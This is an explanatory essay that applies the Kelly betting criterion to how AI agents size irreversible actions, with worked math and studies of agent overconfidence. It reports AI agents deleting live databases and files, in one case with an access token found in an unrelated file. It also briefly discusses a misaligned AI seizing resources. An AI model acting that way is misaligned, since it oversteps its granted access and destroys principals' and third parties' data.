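# Sizing Irreversible Actions When an Agent's Own Estimates Are Unreliable

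## How the Kelly criterion sizes a bet

The Kelly criterion is a rule for deciding how much of a limited fund to commit to a favourable risk. Gamblers and investors have used it since the 1960s. It is relevant to anyone who acts repeatedly, can choose the size of each action, and cannot undo a loss. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for someone by running commands, sending messages or making purchases, is often in that position. For example, it can delete one old backup or all of them, or prepay a supplier for one month or three years. Even if the agent has worked out that such an action will on average bring in more money than it costs, it still has to choose how much to commit, and committing too much can bankrupt the person who relies on it.

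The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The reserve is the amount the agent or its principal can lose before it has to stop operating, like a gambler's bankroll. The stake is the part of the reserve that an action would permanently lose if it went wrong, and f is the stake as a fraction of the reserve. The edge is the expected gain per unit staked. A bet that pays even money and wins 60% of the time has an edge of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or 20 cents per dollar staked.

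### Why maximising expected gain leads to ruin

An agent that maximizes expected gain will stake everything on every bet with a positive edge, because each extra dollar staked raises the expectation. Ferguson's *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* gives the example of an even-money bet that wins two times in three and is offered once a day for 20 days. A player who stakes everything each day has an expected final fortune of about 315 times the starting one, but a 99.97% chance of finishing with nothing, since a single loss is enough. The whole expectation comes from the remaining 0.03% chance of 20 straight wins, which would multiply the fortune about a million times.

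Better odds only delay going broke if a bettor stakes everything each time. If p is the chance of winning each bet, the chance of having gone broke after n bets is 1 − pⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows for any p below 1.

Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, points out that a player who cares only about avoiding ruin should make the smallest bet the rules allow, but that this also minimizes the expected gain. Thorp, the mathematician who first used the Kelly rule at the blackjack tables, wanted a strategy between minimizing the risk of ruin and maximizing the expected gain.

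### Deriving the Kelly stake

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found the criterion while looking for a practical meaning for the rate at which a noisy line carries information. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets. The gambler should stake everything if the wire is perfect. If it sometimes garbles the result, staking everything still maximises expected capital, but the gambler goes broke with probability one if the game continues indefinitely. Kelly therefore had the gambler stake the same fraction of capital every time, and asked which fraction makes the capital grow fastest.

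Let p be the chance that the bet wins and q = 1 − p the chance that it loses. Let b be the net gain per unit staked when it wins: b = 1 at even money, b = 2 at two to one. A win multiplies the reserve by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n rounds with W wins and L losses,

reserve = starting reserve × (1 + bf)^W × (1 − f)^L

The order of the wins and losses makes no difference. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by n gives the average growth per round. Over many rounds the share of wins settles at p and the share of losses at q, so the growth rate settles at

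g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − f)

This is also the expected change in the logarithm of the reserve from a single round. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero: pb/(1 + bf) = q/(1 − f). Multiplying out, and using p + q = 1, leaves

f = (bp − q)/b

The curve bends downward everywhere, so this is its only peak. The result is the Kelly stake, the share of the reserve to bet that maximises the reserve's expected logarithmic growth. Kelly derived the two-outcome case for even-money bets, where the formula reduces to p − q, and Thorp gives the version for uneven payoffs. The numerator, bp − q, is the edge, so Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, write the rule as edge divided by odds. When the edge is zero or negative, the best stake is zero.

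Because the Kelly formula divides the edge by the odds, bets with the same edge can call for very different stakes. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, lists several bets that all have an edge of 14%. The one that pays even money and wins 57% of the time calls for 14% of the reserve, while the one that pays five to one and wins 19% of the time calls for 2.8%. Many of an agent's actions instead offer a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss. If success would bring in a tenth of what failure would destroy (b = 0.1), the action has no edge until its chance of success passes 10/11, or about 91%. At 95%, the Kelly stake is already 45% of the reserve.

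Kelly used the logarithm because the logarithms of gains and losses add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. Daniel Bernoulli had proposed it in 1738 for a different reason, that each extra dollar means less to a richer gambler. Kelly's argument depends on gains and losses compounding. He gives the example of a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and does not let him reinvest the winnings. This gambler should stake the whole dollar every week on whatever has the highest expected gain. An agent is in much the same position with respect to a small budget that its principal refills every Monday, whatever happened the week before, but not with respect to a reserve that nobody will refill.

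### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the Kelly stake for an even-money bet on heads is 0.6 − 0.4 = 20% of the bankroll. A player with $25 stakes $5, then $6 after a win or $4 after a loss. The expected log growth rate is 0.6 ln(1.2) + 0.4 ln(0.8), or about 0.0201 per round, which is roughly 2% compounded.

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, calculated that a player who starts with $25 and bets this stake on each of 300 flips would end with a mean of $3.2 million and a median of $10,504. The same formulas give the mean and median for other stakes.

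| Stake | Log growth per round | Median after 300 rounds | Mean after 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0088 | $346 | $495 |
| 10% (half the Kelly stake) | 0.0150 | $2,279 | $9,506 |
| 20% (the Kelly stake) | 0.0201 | $10,504 | $3.2 million |
| 30% | 0.0147 | $2,087 | $977 million |
| 40% (double the Kelly stake) | −0.0024 | $12 | $266 billion |

The mean keeps rising as the stake rises, because a few extremely lucky runs pull it up. The median rises until the stake reaches the Kelly stake, then falls sharply. Five typical rounds, with three heads and two tails, show why. A 20% stake multiplies the reserve by 1.2³ × 0.8², a gain of about 10.6%. A 40% stake multiplies it by 1.4³ × 0.6², a loss of about 1.2%, even though the player won three of the five rounds.

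The growth curve is almost flat near its peak. A player who stakes 15% or 25% still gets about 93% of the maximum growth. The curve drops at larger stakes, crosses zero at about 39%, and falls without limit as the stake approaches the whole reserve.

Overbetting, or staking more than the Kelly stake, lowers growth and raises risk. A player who stakes 30% of the reserve risks three times as much on every flip as one who stakes 10%, and gets slightly less growth. Ziemba and MacLean conclude that overbetting is never advisable, and the table is consistent with this except for a player who cares only about the mean.

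Fractional Kelly means staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake, such as a half or a quarter. On this coin, half the Kelly stake gives about 75% of the maximum growth and roughly halves the swings in the reserve. Practitioners often stake much less. Ziemba and MacLean describe an investment by Mohnish Pabrai with an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of the investor's wealth, but Pabrai put in 10%. Ziemba and MacLean think a stake far below 97.5% was right, given the other investments available, the risk of a miscalculated probability and the chance of rare disasters.

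People do not size bets this way by instinct. Haghani and Dewey gave 61 players, mostly students of economics and finance and young professionals at finance firms, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin with a 60% chance of heads. They told the players the odds and paid out whatever each had left, up to a cap of $250. In simulations, steadily staking 10% to 20% of the remaining money on each flip reached the cap about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the players reached it, and 28% went bust. Eighteen players bet everything on one flip at some point. The average stake was 15%, well inside the sensible range, but the players swung between tiny bets and huge ones, and the huge ones undid the benefit of a modest average. The cap makes the game an imperfect test of the Kelly rule, since a player close to $250 has reason to stake less, but it gives no player a reason to stake everything.

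### The approximation for small edges

For small stakes and a small edge there is a simpler expression for the growth rate. When x is small, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. Putting the gain or loss from a bet in place of x, and averaging, gives

growth ≈ edge × f − variance × f²/2

The variance here is that of the gain or loss per unit staked. The first term is the stake's average gain. The second is the amount by which fluctuation reduces growth, and because it increases with the square of the stake, it exceeds the first term once the stake is large enough. Thorp derives the same expression for an investment whose price moves continuously, where it is exact.

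The growth curve is now a parabola. It peaks at the Kelly stake, f = edge/variance, where growth equals edge²/(2 × variance). Betting c times the Kelly stake gives c(2 − c) times the maximum growth, which is three quarters of the maximum at half the Kelly stake, seven sixteenths at a quarter, and zero at double. Betting one and a half times the Kelly stake also gives three quarters of the maximum growth, but with three times the volatility of betting half.

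The approximation's accuracy depends on the bet. For a coin that lands heads 53% of the time, Thorp finds that the Kelly stake is 6% and that growth falls to zero at a stake of 11.97%, almost exactly double. For the 60% coin, the variance is 0.96, and the approximation peaks at a stake of 20.8% instead of the true 20%. At a 40% stake, the approximation gives slight growth (0.0032), while the exact formula gives a slight decline.

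The approximation is badly wrong for lopsided bets. For the earlier example of an action that gains a tenth of what it risks and succeeds 95% of the time, it puts the best stake at 78% of the reserve, while the exact answer is 45%. An agent that staked 78% each time would see its reserve shrink. The approximation is therefore justified only when the possible loss is small compared with the reserve, in addition to the edge being small. For an irreversible action, the size of the possible loss is worth checking first.

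### What the formula takes for granted

Kelly proved that in an endless game, a gambler who bets the growth-maximising fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who bets any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. The theorem does not specify how long this takes. In Thorp's figures for a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, the Kelly player is only half a standard deviation ahead of the half-Kelly player after 10,000 flips, which means about a 69% chance of being ahead.

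The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that a rule that wins in the long run need not suit a person with a finite life and other preferences about risk, and that no run is long enough to guarantee a good result. Ziemba, who defends the Kelly rule, concedes both points and gives an example. In 1,000 simulated sequences of 700 bets, each bet with a 14% edge, full Kelly staking turned a starting 1,000 into a median of 17,269, but the worst sequence ended with 18. Kelly himself had granted that when the number of bets is fixed in advance, the choice depends on how the gambler values a fortune against being broke. Samuelson's objection seems right, but it is mostly a reason to stake less than the Kelly amount, and it gives no support to staking more for the sake of growth.

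Ferguson shows that an agent betting in sequence can maximise the expected logarithm of its final reserve by applying the formula to its current reserve at each bet, ignoring what later bets will look like. The agent therefore doesn't need to hold back its reserve today in case a much better opportunity comes along tomorrow. This holds even when the odds change from round to round and when earlier results carry information about later ones, provided that each bet is over before the next begins and the agent knows the probabilities that govern the whole sequence.

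The formula f = (bp − q)/b gives the growth-maximising stake only when p is the true probability of success. Haghani and Dewey could tell their players that probability, but an agent deciding whether to delete a database or sign a contract has only its own estimate. If the agent bets 20% of its reserve on an even-money coin that it rates at 60% heads, and the coin really lands heads 55% of the time, the stake is double the Kelly stake and the reserve stops growing.

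## Working out what an action puts at risk

Unlike a gambler, who knows how much they have bet, an agent that runs a command or signs a contract has to estimate how much it is putting at risk. That estimate can be as wrong as its estimate of the odds.

### Residual loss

The residual loss of an action is what remains lost after backups, refunds and repairs. It includes the cost of the repairs and the downtime. Dividing the residual loss by the reserve gives the stake f in the Kelly formula.

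Reversibility is a matter of degree. Suppose a firm with a $50,000 reserve uses an agent for purchasing, and the agent commits $36,000 to something the firm turns out not to need.

| What the agent did | What the firm can undo | Residual loss | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted an order and cancelled it | Everything | About $0 | 0% |
| Completed the order | The supplier takes the goods back for a 15% fee, and return freight costs $600 | $6,000 | 12% |
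| Signed a three-year contract at $1,000 a month, with three months' notice | Everything after the notice period | $3,000 | 6% |
| Signed the same contract with no way out | Nothing | $36,000 | 72% |

Every action in the table has the same price, but a signed contract with a notice clause costs half as much to undo as an order, even though it sounds more final. Delay can also make an action harder to undo, because return periods end and newer backups overwrite older ones. Vanlightly's *Remediation* gives the example of an email to the wrong person, which nobody can take back once that person has read it. Other failures can be repaired only if someone prepared for them, for instance by logging every operation. Some failures spread, as when corrupted data triggers actions in downstream systems.

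Recovery is uncertain, and using the average loss understates the danger. Suppose a deletion would destroy 80% of the reserve unless a backup works, which it does nine times in ten. The average loss is 8%, but a 10% chance of losing 80% reduces expected logarithmic growth about twice as much as a certain loss of 8%.

### Three deletions in 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, written before the data was recovered. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's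 cloud provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also be used to delete live data.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one fits the sequence of events.

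Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups inside the volume, so deleting it deleted them too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

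Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the company also stores disaster backups at another site. A customer who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but a deletion through the API, the interface for programs, took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that Railway had not made it obvious which kind to choose.

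If the agent's guess had been right, the deletion would have caused almost no residual loss. On Saturday the loss appeared to be three months of bookings, but by Monday it had fallen to a weekend of disruption and repair work. An agent estimating the loss before the deletion should have assumed three months of bookings, because PocketOS had no promise that Railway could restore data from that period.

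In February, Alexey Grigorev nearly lost two and a half years of students' work from an online course platform (alexeyondata, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*). Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what already exists. Grigorev was working on a new laptop and the file was on an old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started building duplicates. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old file across. The agent unpacked the file and then ran Terraform's destroy command, reasoning that this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates individually. But the old file listed the live course platform, so Terraform destroyed the platform. Fortune (2026) traces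 the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop.

The automatic snapshots of the database disappeared too. Amazon's support staff found one that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. While waiting, Grigorev planned how to rescue the course then running, but expected the older courses to be lost permanently.

Grigorev had put the new website in the same Terraform setup as the course platform, although the agent had advised keeping them separate. This saved $5 to $10 a month, or at most $120 a year. If losing the platform would have cost, say, $20,000, a 0.6% yearly chance of such an accident would cancel the saving.

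The September case rests on a developer's Reddit post, since deleted, which TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported on 25 September. The developer had told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, repair the copies and leave the originals alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy of the project, and the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

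That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but link to another location on the disk, in this case the live project. The script followed them. Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 7,332 from the old copy and 48,218 from the live project. It also damaged the local records of Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the extent of the loss.

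Reports of this kind can also be wrong about who was responsible. In October a story spread that an AI agent had deleted the edited episodes of a Swedish reality series. The broadcaster, TV4, denied it (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*) and blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*). The series needed a complete re-edit, which delayed its premiere to 2027. A working backup would have saved the edit regardless of who deleted it.

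### Pricing an action by what it can reach

Deleting a staging volume, some duplicate servers or an old test copy does little harm, and each agent's plan would have been reasonable if the command had affected nothing else. The agents misjudged how much they were putting at risk. The assigned task is a poor guide to that risk. An agent assigned to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

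The safer method is to start with everything the command could destroy with the access it uses, then subtract only the copies that the command cannot touch and that someone has shown can be restored. By this method, the stake for PocketOS was nearly the whole business, because the token covered the entire account and the backups were inside the volume. For the developer with the junctions, it was the whole project. Grigorev's new safeguards follow the same logic, with backups that Terraform does not control and a nightly job that restores the database and runs a query to check that the copy works.

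This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, and it assigns a large stake to almost everything an agent with broad access does. That is a good reason to narrow the access. A token that could only manage domains would have made the PocketOS deletion impossible without hindering the company's ordinary work. Software outside the agent can also estimate the stake before a command runs, which avoids relying on the agent's own view of what the command will affect.

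### When an action resembles a bet

The Kelly argument applies only when losses deplete a reserve, the agent makes a series of decisions, and it can choose how much to stake on each. An agent working for a small company usually meets the first two conditions. The decisions can be of different kinds, since a lost contract and a lost database both deplete the same reserve. But the agent often can't choose how much to stake. For example, it can only delete a volume or leave it alone.

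With a fixed size, the Kelly rule becomes a yes-or-no test. Let G be the gain from success and f the residual loss from failure, both as shares of the reserve. The agent should go ahead only if

p ln(1 + G) + q ln(1 − f) > 0

Someone who cares only about expected gain would use the simpler test pG > qf. The table shows the highest chance of failure each test allows for an action that would gain 1% of the reserve.

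| Residual loss if the action fails | Limit for logarithmic growth | Limit for expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the reserve | 49.7% | 50% |
| 5% | 16.2% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| 60% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 1.0% |

Suppose a backup reduces the loss a failure would cause from 60% of the reserve to 5%. For the same gain, the acceptable chance of failure rises from about 1% to about 16%. An agent that cannot reliably tell a 1% chance of failure from a 3% chance will do better to make the backup than to refine its estimate. Narrower permissions, a shorter contract, and carrying out the action in stages also raise the acceptable chance of failure by reducing the loss.

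The two tests give nearly the same result when the stake is small but diverge as the residual loss approaches the whole reserve, so the choice between them matters most for the largest irreversible actions.

### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson held that this choice is a matter of preference. Maximising the expected logarithm of wealth is best for someone who values each doubling of wealth equally (logarithmic utility) and would therefore be indifferent to a coin flip that either doubles or halves everything they own. Most people would refuse that flip, as Dubach points out in *Bet Sizing at the Frontier*, and the Kelly stake is too large for them. It is too small for a risk-neutral person, who values every dollar equally. Under the small-edge approximation, someone twice as averse to risk as the logarithm implies should stake half the Kelly amount.

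Defenders of the rule reply that, by Kelly's theorem, it wins in the long run regardless of anyone's preferences. In a 1979 paper that Dubach quotes, Samuelson agreed that a bettor who maximises growth will win "with odds that go to one as N soars", but denied that this was a reason to bet that way.

*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* explains why almost always winning is not enough to make a strategy the best one. It uses a game of 100 fair coin flips in which heads triples the stake and tails loses it. The Kelly derivation is based on the typical result, 50 heads and 50 tails. A player who bets half the bankroll each time doubles it on heads and halves it on tails, so in the typical case they end where they started. The Kelly stake, a quarter of the bankroll, typically multiplies the money by about 360. But on average, betting half multiplies the money by nearly five billion, against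 about 130,000 for the Kelly stake. Almost all of that five billion average comes from rare lucky runs, and whether they make up for the typical result depends on how much the player values enormous fortunes. A commenter on *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* similarly concludes that choosing the growth goal that leads to Kelly betting is equivalent to declaring logarithmic utility.

The growth argument is still a sensible default for many principals. A small company that has to live off one reserve for years, for example, has good reason to care about typical results. But the principal still decides how much growth to give up for safety. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* compares staking 20% and 8% of a bankroll on each of 100 flips of the 60% coin, and treats neither as better in itself. The median result is roughly twice as high with the larger stake, but the player ends up with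 less than half the starting money about 9% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the smaller stake.

### Whose reserve counts

An agent should size its bets using its principal's risk preference and reserve, not its own. Suppose a company worth $100 million gives an agent $1,000, and the agent finds an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time. The Kelly stake is $200 if calculated from the agent's budget but $20 million if calculated from the company's wealth, so the agent should bet the whole $1,000. A principal with many such agents would make less money if each one sized its bets to its own budget. A small agent with a large principal should therefore be nearly risk-neutral, even if the principal itself is cautious.

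This holds only if the agent cannot lose more than its budget. The PocketOS agent was doing a small job, but its access put the whole company at risk. It also fails when many agents make the same mistake. If 10,000 agents each risk 0.01% of the reserve on the same false assumption, together they risk all of it.

Some of the loss may fall on third parties. The rental firms that lost their Saturday bookings had not chosen the agent, the token or the backup policy, and many had smaller reserves than a software company would. A loss that would use up only a small share of the principal's reserve can therefore ruin a customer.

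### Staking everything once

Scott Alexander's essay "Kelly Bets on Civilization", on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applied the rule to technologies that could destroy the world, mainly advanced AI. Alexander accepted that technology in general is a great bet, but argued that nobody should stake everything even on a great bet, and that pursuing a technology that could end civilisation means staking everything.

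Many readers disagreed in the comments. Some made Samuelson's point that the rule applies only to people with logarithmic utility. One argued that AI research consists of many separate bets, such as the chess program Stockfish and the chatbot ChatGPT, and that society can bet more on the next one if the last one turned out well. Another replied that refusing a technology altogether is the real 100% bet. A third thought everything depends on the odds, so a one-in-a-million danger from AI should matter little to a civilisation that faces a 10% chance of destruction by nuclear war within a century.

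The Kelly formula helps less here than the essay suggests. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a logarithmic bettor refuses to stake everything on a bet that could fail, whether the chance of failure is one in two or one in a billion. If refusing also carries some chance of total loss, as in the nuclear example, both options score minus infinity and the rule cannot rank them. The long-run growth argument does not help either, because total loss ends the series of bets. The decision then depends on the chance of ruin under each option and on all the later gains that ruin would forfeit.

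Splitting an action into steps reduces the risk only when the steps can fail separately. An agent that deletes one folder and checks the result before deleting the next puts less at risk at a time. A release that could destroy everything still puts everything at risk, however many harmless releases came before it. Refusing to act may also put everything at risk if the opportunity will expire or waiting is itself dangerous, but an agent that declines today can usually act later.

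### Building the attitude to risk into the AI

A 2026 proposal would have developers train AI systems to be risk-averse in resources, so that each extra dollar or unit of computing power matters less to them than the last. Such a system would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The main aim is to protect against systems with goals their developers did not intend. If a risk-neutral system with such goals had a 50% chance of seizing all the world's resources, people would have to offer it more than half of them for it to cooperate. A sufficiently risk-averse system might cooperate for ten cents a day, according to the proposal.

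The proposal recommends constant absolute risk aversion, a utility function under which a system's willingness to take a given gamble does not change as it gets richer. By contrast, a logarithmic bettor takes the certain $40 when it starts with less than $80 and gambles when it starts with more. With constant absolute risk aversion, the best stake on a given bet is a fixed sum, so a growing reserve would not lead the agent to take larger irreversible actions. Critics doubt that developers know how to give a very capable system any chosen preference. The proposal's supporters are unsure that the training would hold in situations far from those it covered, but they think the chance is good enough to justify trying.

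## Measuring how far the agent's estimates can be trusted

An agent's estimate of its chance of success can be wrong for several reasons, and each calls for a different correction.

Suppose an agent puts the chance that a database migration will succeed at 95%. Some of the error in that estimate is random, because the agent might have arrived at 90% or 98% if it had read the files in a different order. The agent may also be systematically overconfident, so that the migrations it rates at 95% succeed only 80% of the time. If it compared ten migration plans and picked the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is probably too high because of selection. And if the agent has never worked with this type of database, its record with other types is a poor guide to how accurate this estimate is.

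Random error slows the reserve's growth even when it averages out to zero. An agent betting on the coin that lands heads 60% of the time might estimate the chance at 50% in half the rounds and at 70% in the others. When it estimates 50%, it stakes nothing. When it estimates 70%, it stakes 40% of the reserve, which is enough to make the reserve shrink slightly over time. An agent that knew the odds would gain about 2% a round, but this one gains nothing, even though its estimates average 60%.

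### Scoring forecasts

Nobody can check a single forecast of 70%, because the action either succeeds or fails. With a few dozen forecasts, the easiest check is to subtract the actual success rate from the average forecast. The difference is the bias, and a positive bias means the agent is overconfident.

Calibration is a stricter standard. An agent is calibrated if the actions it rates as 70% likely to succeed do so 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it gives. Researchers usually measure this by sorting the forecasts into bands and averaging the gap between forecast and success rate across the bands, which gives the expected calibration error.

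Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that an agent that gave its overall success rate as the forecast for every task would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell a safe task from a dangerous one. A ranking score called AUROC measures how well forecasts separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

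The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. It reflects both calibration and the ability to separate successes from failures. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

### How much coding agents overrate themselves

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that typically span several files. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. The second copy made its first estimate before the attempt, when it could read the code but not run it. It estimated again a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and once more after seeing the finished work.

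All three models' forecasts were far too optimistic. The table shows the forecasts they made after completing the work, and what would happen to an agent that used them to bet on its own success at even money.

| Model | Average forecast | Actual success rate | Stake based on the forecast | Typical change in the reserve per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 54% | −40% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 46% | −24% |
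| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 22% | −12% |

The correct stake in every row is zero, because each model failed more often than it succeeded. For Gemini, the expected log growth per round is 0.22 ln(1.54) + 0.78 ln(0.46), or about −0.51. The reserve would typically shrink to about 60% of its size each round, leaving about 8% after five rounds.

The average forecast makes Gemini look better than it was. Most of its forecasts were close to 100%, and those it made before starting work averaged 99%. An agent that acted on a 99% forecast would stake 98% of the reserve and lose that stake at the first failure.

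The forecasts were also poor at ranking tasks. Those made before and after the work scored between 0.51 and 0.64, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with only 100 tasks. Seeing the work in progress made the models less confident but not much better at ranking tasks. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly further on the tasks Claude went on to solve than on those it failed.

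Kaddour and colleagues then told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This cut the bias by 13 to 15 points, but every model remained overconfident. GPT lowered its estimates about as much for good work as for bad, so looking for bugs hadn't helped it tell the two apart. Rescaling GPT's original forecasts to match its record worked better, reducing the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But when forecasts barely separate successes from failures, rescaling moves almost all of them close to the overall success rate, here 35%. The rescaled forecasts would stop the agent from making ruinous bets but wouldn't help it find the tasks worth betting on.

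Newer models are less overconfident on some tasks, but still overconfident enough to matter. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on tasks in a computer's terminal. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, was overconfident by 13 points on the easier of two benchmarks and 15 on the harder one. The other two, small models with about nine billion parameters each, were overconfident by 22 to 41 points.

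On the harder benchmark, GLM-5.2 forecast a success rate of about 77%, as Gemini did, but succeeded about 62% of the time, so it was overconfident by about 15 points. An even-money bet on its success would still be a good one, with a Kelly stake of about 25%. But staking the 54% that its forecast implies would shrink the reserve by 2% to 3% in a typical round.

Training can reduce this overconfidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for step-by-step forecasts that matched how each attempt turned out. On simulated household tasks, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it remained much worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Such forecasts are therefore more useful for deciding whether to start than whether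 to carry on.

### Tasks with many steps

Many irreversible actions come at the end of a long chain of steps, and accurate forecasts for each step are not enough to forecast whether the whole chain will succeed. Suppose each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of success, and one failure spoils the result. Multiplying the chances gives 36% for the whole task, which is correct only if the steps fail independently. If they all depend on one assumption, such as which server the agent is connected to, they may all succeed or fail together, in which case the chance is 95%. If exactly one step is bound to fail, and each is equally likely to be the one, the chance is zero.

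Lin and colleagues prove the general point with a two-step example and recommend checking forecasts of the final outcome separately at each stage of a task. In their experiments with four models, averaging across all stages concealed overconfidence that appeared only late in long tasks. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict the outcome more accurately than a simple forecast based on the number of steps taken so far. The late forecasts matter most for an agent that deletes the old database as its last step.

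### The optimizer's curse

Even when an agent's estimates are right on average, the options it chooses will tend to turn out worse than it estimated. Decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives everyday examples, such as choosing a checkout lane that turns out slower than it looked.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's main example. Suppose ten options are all worth zero, and the agent's estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, it overestimates that option by 1.54 on average. The average overestimate grows with the number of options. It would be zero with one option and 0.85 with three.

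The proof holds whatever the options' true values are. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's overestimate averages zero, so the chosen option's averages zero or more.

Suppose an agent estimates its chance of winning each of ten even-money bets, with a standard error of five percentage points. If all ten are fair coin flips, the best-looking bet will appear to have about a 57.7% chance of winning. The Kelly stake on that estimate is 15% of the reserve, and betting that much would typically shrink the reserve by about 1.2% a round.

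The optimizer's curse weakens when one option is clearly better than the rest, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in their simulation, raising the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard error apart. An agent choosing among these options picks the best one 73% of the time but still overestimates what it will get. Errors that affect all the options equally do not contribute to the curse, because they give no option an advantage, but they still bias the estimates.

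Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement. Before looking at the estimates, the agent sets a prior, which describes how the true values of such options usually vary. It also states how accurate its estimates are. Bayes' rule then adjusts each estimate toward the prior's average, adjusting more strongly when the estimate is less accurate. The agent chooses the option with the highest corrected value. Because that value is the average true value of options that look this good, choosing the highest one no longer leads to disappointment on average.

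The correction can change which option ranks highest. Suppose the true values of such options average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A plan with an estimate of 3 and a standard error of 2 then has a corrected value of 0.6, while a plan with an estimate of 2 and a standard error of 0.5 has a corrected value of 1.6. The agent should therefore prefer the second plan.

All of this depends on the prior, and Ben-Haim asks where the agent is supposed to get it. In the example of ten worthless options, an agent that knew they were all worthless would correct the estimate of 1.54 to zero. An agent that assumed their values varied with a standard deviation of 1 would correct it only to 0.77, and one that assumed a standard deviation of 2 would correct it only to 1.23. A prior that is too wide can therefore leave most of the overestimate in place. The best source for a prior is past results for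 similar options, which is one reason to keep a record of them.

### Selection and unfamiliar problems together

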